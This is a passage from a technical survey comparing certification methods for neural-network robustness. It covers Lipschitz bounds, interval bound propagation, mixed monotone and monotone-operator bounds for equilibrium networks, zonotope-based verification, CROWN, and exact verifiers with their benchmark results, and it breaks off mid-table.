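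For some equilibrium networks, only one of the bounds exists. The matrix W with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) rotates vectors by 45 degrees and shrinks them by about 15%. Its ℓ2 measure is 0.6, so the Euclidean monotone-operator bound applies, with m = 0.4. Its ℓ∞ measure is 1.2, and no choice of η lowers it, so the mixed monotone theorem gives no bound. For the earlier network in which one neuron feeds 25 others, only the mixed monotone bound applies.

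### When each bound is exact

**Lipschitz bounds.** With two classes, a score with Lipschitz constant 1 gives an exact certificate if it changes at a rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. A linear score with a weight vector of length 1 does this. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score is meant to equal the distance to the boundary. A smooth score equals that distance near the boundary if its gradient has length exactly 1 there.

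Without the smoothness condition, preserving gradient length removes one source of looseness but does not guarantee an exact certificate. For example, a score of one variable could climb from 1 to 2, fall back to 1, and repeat this forever, with slope 1 or −1 wherever the slope is defined. The score never reaches zero, so the exact radius is infinite, but the certified radius is never more than 2. Networks built from square orthogonal matrices and MaxMin activations also keep the length of each score's gradient fixed, but their scores can have similar kinks, so their certificates are not guaranteed to be exact either.

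**Interval bounds.** IBP is exact for a single layer, so any looseness comes from composing layers. With two linear layers, input j reaches output i through every hidden neuron k, and the path through k contributes a_k, the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues show that IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each pair of input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. This is the condition for |Σa_k| to equal Σ|a_k|.

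Nonnegative weights satisfy the condition, as do some mixtures of signs, but the restriction is severe. Suppose no weight is zero, and consider the four entries of the combined matrix W₂W₁ that connect two inputs to two outputs. If the condition holds, each entry has the same sign as the product of the two weights on the path through any one hidden neuron. If we use the same neuron for all four entries, the product of their signs includes each weight's sign twice, so it is positive. Three of the signs therefore determine the fourth. Mao and colleagues conclude that at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d-by-d matrix are free, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. A two-dimensional rotation by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees has an odd number of negative entries, so no two layers without zero weights can produce it and keep the intervals exact.

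The mixed monotone box is exact if no neuron inhibits another and no input lowers any neuron. N and U⁻ are then zero, and the doubled equation splits into two copies of the original network, one with input x_lo and one with input x_hi, so the network reaches both limits of the box. Raising the input of such a network never lowers its state. The box remains exact even if neurons damp themselves through negative self-weights, which the plain interval equation does not handle exactly.

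An exact box can still give an inexact certificate, as it did for the two-neuron network. When the network preserves order, the certificate is also exact if the entries of C_i − C_j all have the same sign.

### Tightness in wide and deep networks

Few networks meet the conditions for exactness, so Mao and colleagues measure how far a network is from meeting them. Their propagation tightness is the half-width of the smallest box divided by the half-width of IBP's box. A value of 1 means IBP's box is exact, and 0.01 means it is 100 times too wide.

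Before training, tightness is low. In a network of two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, with d hidden neurons and independent, zero-mean normal weights, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs. These products mostly cancel, so the size of the sum grows only like √d. IBP adds their absolute values, and that total grows like d. The expected tightness is therefore about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. With ReLU between the layers, it is √2 times as large, the same as for a linear network with half as many hidden neurons.

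Adding depth loosens interval bounds more than adding width does. Mao and colleagues prove that the expected tightness of an L-layer network is at most the two-layer value for its narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). For six linear layers with 500 neurons each, the expected tightness is therefore at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Smaller initial weights don't improve tightness, because they shrink both boxes by the same factor.

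In ReLU networks the smallest box is too hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues compare how fast the two boxes start to grow as ε rises from zero. They checked this local measure on a small MNIST network against exact values from an integer-programming solver. The average error was below 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

Training can change the tightness of IBP by a factor of several hundred. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images found by an attack, gave a tightness of 0.001 for ε = 2/255 and 0.007 for ε = 8/255. Training against the worst loss that IBP allows gave 0.803 and 0.977. At ε = 2/255, IBP's boxes were therefore about 1,000 times too wide after adversarial training, but only about 25% too wide after training with IBP.

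A wider hidden layer can keep the boxes from growing, a benefit that the results for random weights don't show. Suppose the data lie in a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, and a network compresses each point to k numbers and then reconstructs it. The network can reproduce every data point perfectly, but for k = 100 the smallest box around the reconstruction is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and IBP's box is about 64 times as wide. A hidden layer as wide as the input avoids both increases because it can copy every coordinate.

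### Repeated steps

Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and update a hidden state at each step, so interval errors can build up over thousands of steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study when this happens. The networks they consider include state-space models such as Mamba, whose update has the form

h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t

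Here h_t is the state, and T_t and u_t are a matrix and a vector that may depend on the input. If T_t is a fixed matrix at each step, a perturbation that enters at step s reaches step t through the product T_t ⋯ T_{s+1}. The smallest box uses the absolute value of this product, and IBP uses the product of the absolute values, just as for layers. Xie and Alanwar prove that propagating boxes step by step loses no tightness exactly when these two matrices give the same widths for the perturbations. This holds for diagonal matrices and for nonnegative matrices. Xie and Alanwar link the nonnegative case to the comparison principle for order-preserving systems, which is also why the mixed monotone box can be exact.

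Their counterexample is a 45-degree rotation that also shrinks the state. When T has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) and there is a small input perturbation at each step, the true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. IBP's half-width is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 steps. Disks work much better here because a rotated disk is still a disk. For fixed rotations and scalings with one real input, Xie and Alanwar prove that the disk's radius is at most π/2 times that of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains all reachable states.

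In Mamba, each state variable has its own nonnegative decay factor, so boxes are exact over time once IBP has computed intervals for T_t and u_t. Those intervals can be loose, and Xie and Alanwar find that this looseness is large in normally trained models. In LSTMs, an older recurrent design, the boxes can also become loose over time. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose true range of states shrinks in proportion to ε. For every positive ε, its IBP box grows to a width of at least 0.94, although the units can only take values between −1 and 1.

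### What interval analysis cannot certify

Training can make intervals almost exact, but some classification tasks have no network on which IBP works perfectly. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* using the points −2, 0 and 2, of which only 0 belongs to the positive class. The function 1 − |x| separates them with an exact radius of 1 at every point. A network with two hidden neurons computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but IBP certifies the middle point only up to a radius of 0.5, because it lets both neurons be active at once.

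A different network can do better, but no network lets IBP certify every radius below 1 at all three points. If one did, its output would have to be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, there is an interval strictly between them on which IBP cannot exclude that value. Here, IBP cannot exclude zero on some interval inside (−1, 1). A ball of radius less than 1 around the middle point contains that interval, so IBP fails to certify that radius.

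Mirman and colleagues show only that no single network lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and any distance δ > 0, some network has IBP boxes within δ of the function's true range. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) gives an earlier theorem of this kind. Applied to 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01, the 2020 theorem provides a network on which IBP certifies all three points up to a radius of 0.99. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result explains why certified accuracy lags behind ordinary accuracy, but losing an arbitrarily small part of the radius can't account for a large gap. The difficulty of finding such networks, or the size they need, is a more plausible explanation.

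Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, where the required outputs alternate between 1 and −1. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, IBP fails to certify a radius of α for at least one of them, however many neurons the network has. For α = 0.5, IBP fails with nine points, even though a network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius below 1.

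Tighter relaxations also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that methods more precise than IBP can exactly analyse networks for more functions of one variable. But for some functions of several variables, even convex, piecewise linear ones that never decrease, no method that relaxes each neuron separately, such as CROWN, can exactly analyse any ReLU network that represents the function. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this limit for general ReLU networks to methods that relax several neurons together. These methods can become exact if we add a polynomial number of suitable neurons to the network or split the input region into convex pieces. Methods that relax each neuron separately do not become exact when neurons are added.

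### What layer-by-layer ℓ∞ Lipschitz networks cannot represent

Lipschitz networks face a more damaging limit in the ℓ∞ norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) considers networks in which every weight matrix has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1 and every activation acts on one neuron at a time with slope at most 1. It proves that for every non-constant logical function that ignores the order of its d inputs, there is a dataset on which these networks certify a radius of at most 1/(2d). One such function is OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Any two different points with coordinates 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart, so a radius of 1/2 should be possible, and for OR the 1-Lipschitz scores max(x) and 1 − max(x) achieve it.

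For OR, a short argument gives the same limit. Take the zero vector and the d vectors with a single 1.

1. Switching on input i changes the value of a first-layer neuron by at most its weight for that input. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the d possible changes do too.
2. A neuron in a later layer combines earlier ones with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Its d changes therefore also add up to at most 1.
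3. The difference between the two scores has d changes that add up to at most 2.
4. If every point has a margin of at least c, each switch must change this difference by at least 2c. This gives 2cd ≤ 2, so c is at most 1/d and the certified radius, c/2, is at most 1/(2d).

With 784 inputs, the limit is about 0.0006. IBP can certify much larger radii on the same points, using a network whose score for "1" is the sum of ReLU(x_i − 1/2) over all inputs and whose score for "0" is the constant 0.01. Around the zero vector, every ReLU stays at zero for any ε up to 1/2. Around a vector with a single 1, the corresponding ReLU is at least 1/2 − ε. IBP therefore certifies every radius below 0.49, more than 700 times the limit for the constrained Lipschitz networks. Theorem 2 guarantees only that IBP is no worse than the product of norms, but this example shows that it can be much better.

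Zhang and colleagues also prove that the constrained networks are poor at approximating the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1. Their worst-case error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), barely better than the 1/2 achieved by always answering 1/2. Networks can avoid these limits by using operations that compare several neurons. Two layers are enough if each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector. MaxMin networks compare neurons only in pairs, and for some logical functions they need a depth that grows in proportion to d.

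### Four causes of the gap

The proofs and counterexamples point to four reasons why certificates fall short of the exact radius.

| Cause | Bounds it affects | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost correlation between neurons | IBP, plain interval and mixed monotone bounds, and Lipschitz bounds that treat the scores separately | Bounding score differences directly; linear relaxations such as CROWN |
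| Global constants used locally | Products of norms, LipSDP, monotone-operator and matrix-measure bounds | Lipschitz constants for a ball around x; intervals, which use the actual input |
| Layer-by-layer composition | Products of norms and IBP | LipSDP, which bounds all the layers together |
| Mismatch of norms | ℓ2 certificates against ℓ∞ perturbations, and boxes around rotated sets | A bound in the attacker's norm, or a shape that suits the layer, such as a disk |

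Removing one cause of looseness can introduce another. An ℓ2 bound loses nothing under rotations, but converting it to ℓ∞ loosens it. How much each cause contributes depends on the trained weights, so it can only be determined by measuring trained networks.

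## Experiments that apply several bounds to the same trained network

The most direct way to compare bounds on trained weights is to apply several of them to the same network. Each input's exact robust radius is then the same for every bound, so any difference in certified accuracy comes from the bounds. The result holds only for that network. It doesn't show which bound to use in training, because training can make a network easy to certify with one method and hard with another. The experiments below all date from 2020 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards.

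### Three families on one NEMON

Jafarpour and colleagues ran the main comparison in the paper that introduced the mixed monotone bound. They trained a NEMON with 100 hidden neurons on MNIST for 15 epochs, without robustness training, and kept its ℓ∞ matrix measure at or below zero. They then applied four tests to all 10,000 test images at a range of ℓ∞ radii.

| Test | Seconds for 10,000 images | Outcome |
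|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound from the ℓ∞ matrix measure | 2.25 | Looser than both mixed monotone tests |
| Plain interval equation | 218.1 | Certified no image at any radius tested |
| Mixed monotone bound, separate scores | 9.09 | Tighter than the Lipschitz bound |
| Mixed monotone bound, score differences | 11.29 | Tightest |

Theorems 3 and 4 guarantee that the mixed monotone box lies inside the Lipschitz box, and inside the plain interval box whenever that exists. Bounding score differences also never loosens the result. The ranking was therefore known before the experiment, which could only show how much each step helps. The size of these differences is less clear than the ranking because the paper plots certified accuracy as curves and does not list the values.

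The Lipschitz test was weaker than it needed to be. With the measure at or below zero, the denominator in the published formula is 1, so the Lipschitz constant is ‖U‖‖C‖ in weighted norms. The weights between neurons affect this constant only through the choice of η. The test also subtracted 2Lε from the margin instead of bounding each score difference, so the fair comparison is with the mixed monotone test on separate scores. The comparison did not include the Euclidean monotone-operator bound, which did best on the two-neuron network. A NEMON need not satisfy the condition for that bound.

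The zero for the plain interval equation probably has more to do with this type of network than with intervals in general. The measure condition does not guarantee that the plain equation has a usable solution, and the NEMON training formula makes failure likely. When the measure is at or below zero, the formula becomes W = T − D, where D contains the absolute row sums of T. Every self-weight is then zero or negative and, with equal weights η, at least as large in magnitude as the total strength of the connections from all other neurons.

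The plain equation handles negative self-weights badly. Each row of |W| sums to at least twice the total strength of the connections from other neurons. If that total is 1/2 or more for every neuron, the spectral radius of |W| is at least 1, and the convergence theorem for the plain iteration does not apply. The mixed monotone bound, which is also an interval bound, did best on the same network.

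The running times also suggest that the plain iteration did not converge. It took 24 times as long as the mixed monotone iteration, although a step of each takes about the same amount of work. It may have run until it reached a step limit, but the paper does not give the cause. The interval box printed for the two-neuron example also appears to come from a coding error. If the MNIST test used the same code, its result of zero and its running time are both in doubt.

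The mixed monotone test on separate scores took four times as long as the Lipschitz test, although in principle computing the box takes about two forward passes. This is probably because the code works with the two limits directly, which takes four matrix products per step instead of two. The slowest mixed monotone test took about 1.1 milliseconds per image.

This is the only study considered here that tests Lipschitz, interval and contraction-based bounds in a single experiment. It covers one network with 100 neurons, and its researchers developed both the network design and the best-performing bound. The theorems make the ranking trustworthy, but they don't establish whether the differences would be similar on a larger network.

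### An experiment that changes the network instead

Davydov and colleagues certified equilibrium networks with the mixed monotone bound and layered networks with interval bound propagation (IBP), so their experiment does not compare the two bounds on the same network. The equilibrium networks had 100 neurons and 89,710 trainable parameters, and the layered networks had five hidden layers and 93,200 parameters.

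These two bounds are identical on a layered network, so the experiment in effect applies one bound to two kinds of network. After training for certification, the five equilibrium networks averaged 83.13% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, compared with 79.26% for the five layered networks. This is evidence about the architectures and how well they train, not about how tight the bounds are. Jafarpour and colleagues later trained implicit networks for robustness and compared them with models from other training methods, so the networks differed in that comparison too.

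In the study by Davydov and colleagues, an attack at radius 0.1 reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained equilibrium networks to 8.04% on average, which is a useful reference for the NEMON comparison. No sound bound could have certified a higher accuracy at that radius, so bounds can differ noticeably on ordinarily trained networks of this kind only at smaller radii.

### A second comparison, from two papers

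*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* tests the Euclidean monotone-operator bound against semidefinite programs on one MNIST network with 87 hidden neurons and m = 20. The programs start from an exact description of ReLU. For an input v, the output z equals max(0, v) exactly when z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ v and z ≥ 0. Relaxing the products of variables turns this description into a convex problem that a solver can handle. The paper builds three models from it:

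- The robustness model bounds each score difference over the ball of permitted inputs, which takes up to nine programs per image.
- The ellipsoid model encloses all reachable outputs in an ellipsoid, with one program per image.
- The Lipschitz model computes one constant that covers all the test images.

Müller, Fischer and colleagues later tested the same network with their verifier, Craft, and with a version of Craft restricted to boxes (*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, 2023). Together, the two papers give a second comparison across the families of bounds. Both use the first 100 test images. All radii below are in the ℓ∞ norm.

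| Method | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.05 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean monotone-operator bound, as converted in the paper | 0 | 0 | Negligible |
| Semidefinite Lipschitz model | 24 | 0 | About 1,500 s, once |
| Ellipsoid model | 92 | 0 | About 500 s per image |
| Semidefinite robustness model | 99 | 24 | About 1,350 s per image |
| Craft with boxes only | Not reported | 0 | 0.4 s per image |
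| Craft | 99 | 30 | 1.4 s at 0.01, 16 s at 0.05, per image |

When Müller and colleagues ran the robustness model themselves, it certified 98 images at a radius of 0.01 instead of 99. At 0.02, it certified 92 and Craft certified 98. Both methods certified 5 images at 0.07 and none at 0.1. Craft's lead at 0.05 is six images out of 100, so its advantage is much clearer in speed than in tightness. However, the semidefinite models were timed on a laptop and Craft on a graphics processor.

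Box-only Craft found a finite box of hidden states for each of the 100 images, but every box was too wide to certify the prediction, so it failed for a different reason than the plain interval equation did on the NEMON. It also ran the boxes through the steps of a splitting solver instead of solving that equation. Neither paper tests the mixed monotone bound.

### How the norm conversion weakened the monotone-operator bound

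The zeros for the monotone-operator bound depend partly on how the paper converted the bound from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ perturbations. The bound gives an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 4.80 for this network. The paper multiplied the hidden state's constant by √784 = 28 and then by the ℓ∞ norm of C, which gave an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of about 824. The test requires the margin to exceed 2Lε, so an image passes only if its margin exceeds about 1,650ε, where ε is measured on the network's own input scale.

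It is better to compute the ℓ2 radius first and then divide it by 28. An image then needs a margin of only

√2 · 28 · 4.80 · ε ≈ 190ε

The semidefinite Lipschitz model lowered the ℓ∞ constant to about 109, which requires a margin of 218ε. Dividing the ℓ2 radius would therefore have certified every image that this model certified, including the 24 at radius 0.01, without half an hour of computation. The robustness model would still have been far ahead with 99 images at this radius, but the fair comparison is with at least 24 images rather than 0.

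For ℓ2 perturbations, the semidefinite program reduced the Lipschitz constant only from 4.80 to 4.67. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, both constants certified 91 images, while the robustness and ellipsoid models certified 99. This difference may overstate how loose the Lipschitz constants are, because the paper's test again required a margin of 2Lε, although √2·Lε is enough in the ℓ2 norm.

### Why Craft's sets are tighter than boxes

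Craft describes the hidden states with a zonotope, a set in which each neuron's value is a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. Because neurons share these variables, the set captures how their values change together. A box in effect gives each neuron its own variable, so it loses this information.

A two-neuron equilibrium network that Müller and colleagues use as an example shows the difference. Its equations are

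z₁ = max(0, −4z₁ − z₂ + x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = max(0, z₁ − 4z₂ − x₁ + x₂)

The network's decision depends on whether z₁ − z₂ is positive. Consider the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 around (0.2, 0.5), and write x₁ = 0.2 + 0.05ν₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.05ν₂, with ν₁ and ν₂ between −1 and 1. Both neurons stay active, so solving the linear equations gives

z₁ = 0.1231 + 0.0115ν₁ + 0.0077ν₂

z₂ = 0.0846 − 0.0077ν₁ + 0.0115ν₂

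z₁ − z₂ = 0.0385 + 0.0192ν₁ − 0.0038ν₂

The smallest possible difference is 0.0385 − 0.0231 = 0.0154, so the prediction is robust. Most of the effect of ν₂ cancels because it moves both neurons in the same direction. A box bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture this cancellation. Even the smallest box around the hidden states allows z₁ to fall by 0.0192 while z₂ rises by 0.0192, which leaves a difference of exactly zero. The mixed monotone box is wider and gives a lower bound of −0.0115. The exact robustness radius is 0.083, but the smallest box certifies only radii below 0.05, and the mixed monotone box only radii below 0.038.

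ReLU complicates matters when a neuron can change state. Craft then replaces ReLU with a linear function plus an error term that covers the difference. For an equilibrium network, Craft also has to show that its set contains every equilibrium, which it does as follows:

1. It starts from the equilibrium at x and applies steps of the solver to the whole set of inputs and hidden states.
2. After each step, it checks whether the new set lies inside the previous one. If it does, the real solver can never leave the set. Since the solver converges to the unique equilibrium for each input, the set must contain all the equilibria.
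3. It applies more solver steps to tighten the set. No equilibrium is lost, because a solver step maps each equilibrium to itself.
4. It bounds the score differences over the final set.

Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete in general, and zonotopes gain error variables as the steps continue. Craft therefore regularly replaces its zonotope with a slightly larger one that has one shared variable per neuron, plus a separate box. The matrix of shared coefficients is then square and invertible, so Craft can conservatively check containment in time cubic in the number of neurons.

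Müller and colleagues removed parts of Craft one at a time on the 87-neuron network at radius 0.05. Without the tightening in step 3, Craft certified none of the 100 images. Craft enlarges its sets before checking containment, because a loose set shrinks more easily. Without this enlargement, it found a valid set for only 50 images and certified 9. Optimising the slopes of the linear ReLU approximations raised the number certified from 24, the same as the semidefinite robustness model, to 30.

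Craft also ran on networks too large for the semidefinite programs. The table shows how many of the first 100 images in each test set each network classified correctly, how many stayed correct under attack, and how many Craft certified.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ℓ∞ radius | Correct | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 |
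| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 96 | 73 | 24 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 |

The average time per correctly classified image was between 13 and 41 seconds. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to certify. The convolutional networks have the most hidden neurons, but Craft certified a larger share of images for them than for the other networks, which surprised Müller and colleagues.

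### Layered networks

For layered networks, linear relaxations such as CROWN are the main alternative to interval bounds. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* compares the two on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, measuring the average width of the intervals bounding the ten class scores on 100 test images.

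The comparison includes linear bound propagation (LBP), which bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input and passes these functions forward through the network. LBP needs only one forward pass, so it takes much less computation than CROWN. CROWN-LBP uses LBP's bounds on the hidden neurons and makes a backward pass only for the final scores. CROWN-IBP does the same with bounds from IBP.

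Over a wide range of radii, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave intervals 10 to 1,000 times narrower than those from IBP and CROWN-IBP. The comparison excludes full CROWN because it needed more than the GPU's 12 GB of memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. Intervals that are 1,000 times narrower can still be too wide to certify anything, so these ratios do not show how much certified accuracy improves.

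Interval bound propagation (IBP) does badly on this network because, at a radius of 2/255, its bounds allow most neurons, and nearly all of those in the later layers, to be either active or inactive. The errors therefore keep growing from layer to layer.

*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness with its own benchmark, compares a wider range of verifiers on trained layered networks of several sizes. Exact verifiers worked best on the small networks. On larger ones they were too slow, and linear relaxations usually did best. Most other methods were so loose that they certified almost no images. Semidefinite programs were usually too slow to be practical.

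The survey also finds that Lipschitz bounds usually give no useful certificates for networks trained without a constraint on their sensitivity. It says the product of spectral norms is usually too loose for these networks, although regularising the product during training can give useful ℓ2 certificates. This agrees with earlier measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

### When training removes the difference between bounds

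Linear relaxations have almost no advantage over IBP on networks trained with IBP. The supplementary materials include a medium-sized MNIST network trained with IBP at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. At that radius, IBP failed to certify 15.85% of the test images, and CROWN-LBP, a far more precise method, failed to certify 15.84%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

IBP and LBP give similar bounds on these networks because most neurons are dead, meaning that their inputs stay negative throughout the ball and their outputs stay at zero. Both methods describe a dead neuron exactly, which leaves little for LBP's linear functions to improve. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU in an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network without changing the weights. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The gap between the bounds grew as the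 slope increased, and at a slope of 0.01 LBP was already much tighter than IBP.

The benchmark in *SoK* shows that training can strongly favour particular verifiers. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, IBP and CROWN certified many images, while the other methods failed. IBP can come last on an ordinary network but nearly match the best method on one trained for it. The survey gives a similar example from randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. Networks trained for smoothing predict well under noise, but linear relaxations are loose on them because many of their neurons can switch between active and inactive.

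## How far certified radii lie from exact verification and from attacks

Even the tightest certificate may fall far short of the exact radius. The best way to measure the shortfall is to compare the certificate with a complete verifier, which, given enough time, either proves that an input is robust at a given radius or finds an adversarial example. Attacks are a less reliable comparison, because part of the gap may come from a weak attack.

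### How complete verifiers work

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn verification into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input v and output z, where v can range from l < 0 to u > 0. The program gives the neuron a variable a, which is either 0 or 1, and requires

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ v − l(1 − a)

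These conditions force z to equal v when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. The solver searches the combinations of 0s and 1s for the smallest margin. If we let a take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, in which the point (v, z) can lie anywhere in a triangle. The triangle's upper edge is the line that CROWN uses. The linear program is fast to solve and sound, but conservative.

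A neuron that cannot change state needs no variable a, so the difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons remain undecided. Tjeng and colleagues first bound every neuron with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for those still undecided.

The other common approach is branch and bound, which α,β-CROWN uses. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place. It starts from CROWN's linear bounds and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent. If the bound on the margin is still not positive, it splits the problem in two, for example by making one undecided ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other, and bounds each half again. It can also split the input region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that after enough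 splits, the pieces are small enough for the linear bounds to often suffice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a newer step, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the search region that cannot contain a counterexample and can greatly reduce the number of pieces.

Splitting on neurons can certify a prediction when interval bounds and a linear program can't. Suppose z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. Interval bounds allow each neuron to reach 2, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin. The linear program limits z₁ + z₂ to 3, which raises the bound to −0.5 but still doesn't certify the prediction. Splitting on the first neuron alone doesn't improve this bound. Splitting on both gives four cases, each with a linear margin. The largest value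 of z₁ + z₂ across them is 2, so the exact worst-case margin is 0.5 and the prediction is robust.

### Certificates and attacks compared with exact results

Tjeng and colleagues used their verifier to measure how far certified radii fall below exact distances on small MNIST networks. For each of 100 images, they computed the exact distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. They compared it with four faster lower bounds, including linear relaxations and a bound from a local Lipschitz constant. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best lower bound averaged less than half of the exact distance, and the gap grew with depth. They note that such bounds are weak on networks whose training did not target them.

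An attack came much closer to the exact distance in a similar test. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used exact verification on small networks to evaluate an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack's adversarial examples were often only 6.6% to 13% farther from the original input than the nearest ones. On small networks, an attack may therefore estimate the exact radius better than a certificate does, but it can't guarantee that no closer adversarial example exists.

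Exact results also show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from each of its two causes. Tjeng and colleagues found the exact robust accuracy of five MNIST networks, listed below. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in a direction that increases the network's error, then pulls it back into the permitted ball. The first four networks share one architecture, and each was trained at its own radius to minimise a bound based on a linear program. The fifth is a smaller network trained on adversarial examples. The certified figures were the best available before the study.

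| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Certified | Exact | Under PGD | Gap due to the certificate | Gap due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 1.44 points | 0.27 points |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 6.82 points | 1.14 points |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 9.24 points | 3.09 points |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 13.51 points | 9.76 points |
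| Fully connected | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% | 5.67 points | 0.71 points |

The certificate accounts for most of the gap in every row, but the attack's share varies from 11% for the fully connected network to 42% at radius 0.4, so subtracting a fixed fraction wouldn't correct for weak attacks. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the exact radius was close to the tested radius ε. This is expected, because an attack that needs a perturbation 10% larger than necessary fails on every image whose exact radius is just below ε.

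### What complete verifiers leave undecided

A complete verifier gives an exact answer only if it finishes. Tjeng and colleagues tested two convolutional networks with 4,804 neurons each at radius 0.1. In the network trained against the linear-program bound, an average of 121 neurons were undecided, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. In the adversarially trained network, an average of 546 were undecided, and the verifier took 136 seconds per image. It reached its time limit on 3% of the images for this second network, so that network's exact robust accuracy is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%.

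Current verifiers handle much harder networks, but they also run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with recent methods that aim for high certified accuracy. For each network, α,β-CROWN was allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. One of the datasets, TinyImageNet, contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. For each network in the table, the exact robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the unresolved share.

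| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Certified | Unresolved | Range for exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
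| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower network's, but the wide network may well be more robust, because its range of possible robust accuracy contains the other's entire range. The 2,994 unresolved cases alone took about 35 days of computing time. At 8/255, the ranges are less than two points wide, so little uncertainty remains.

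The competition's scores measure how well a verifier handles hard cases, because organisers and participants select them and several benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can already certify. The scores therefore do not show what share of a test set a verifier can certify, or how conservative it is.

### Three relaxations on one network

Besides complete verifiers, more precise relaxations can also improve on the linear program. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) compared three relaxations of increasing precision on one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained with a robustness penalty derived from semidefinite programming.

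| Method | Share of images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
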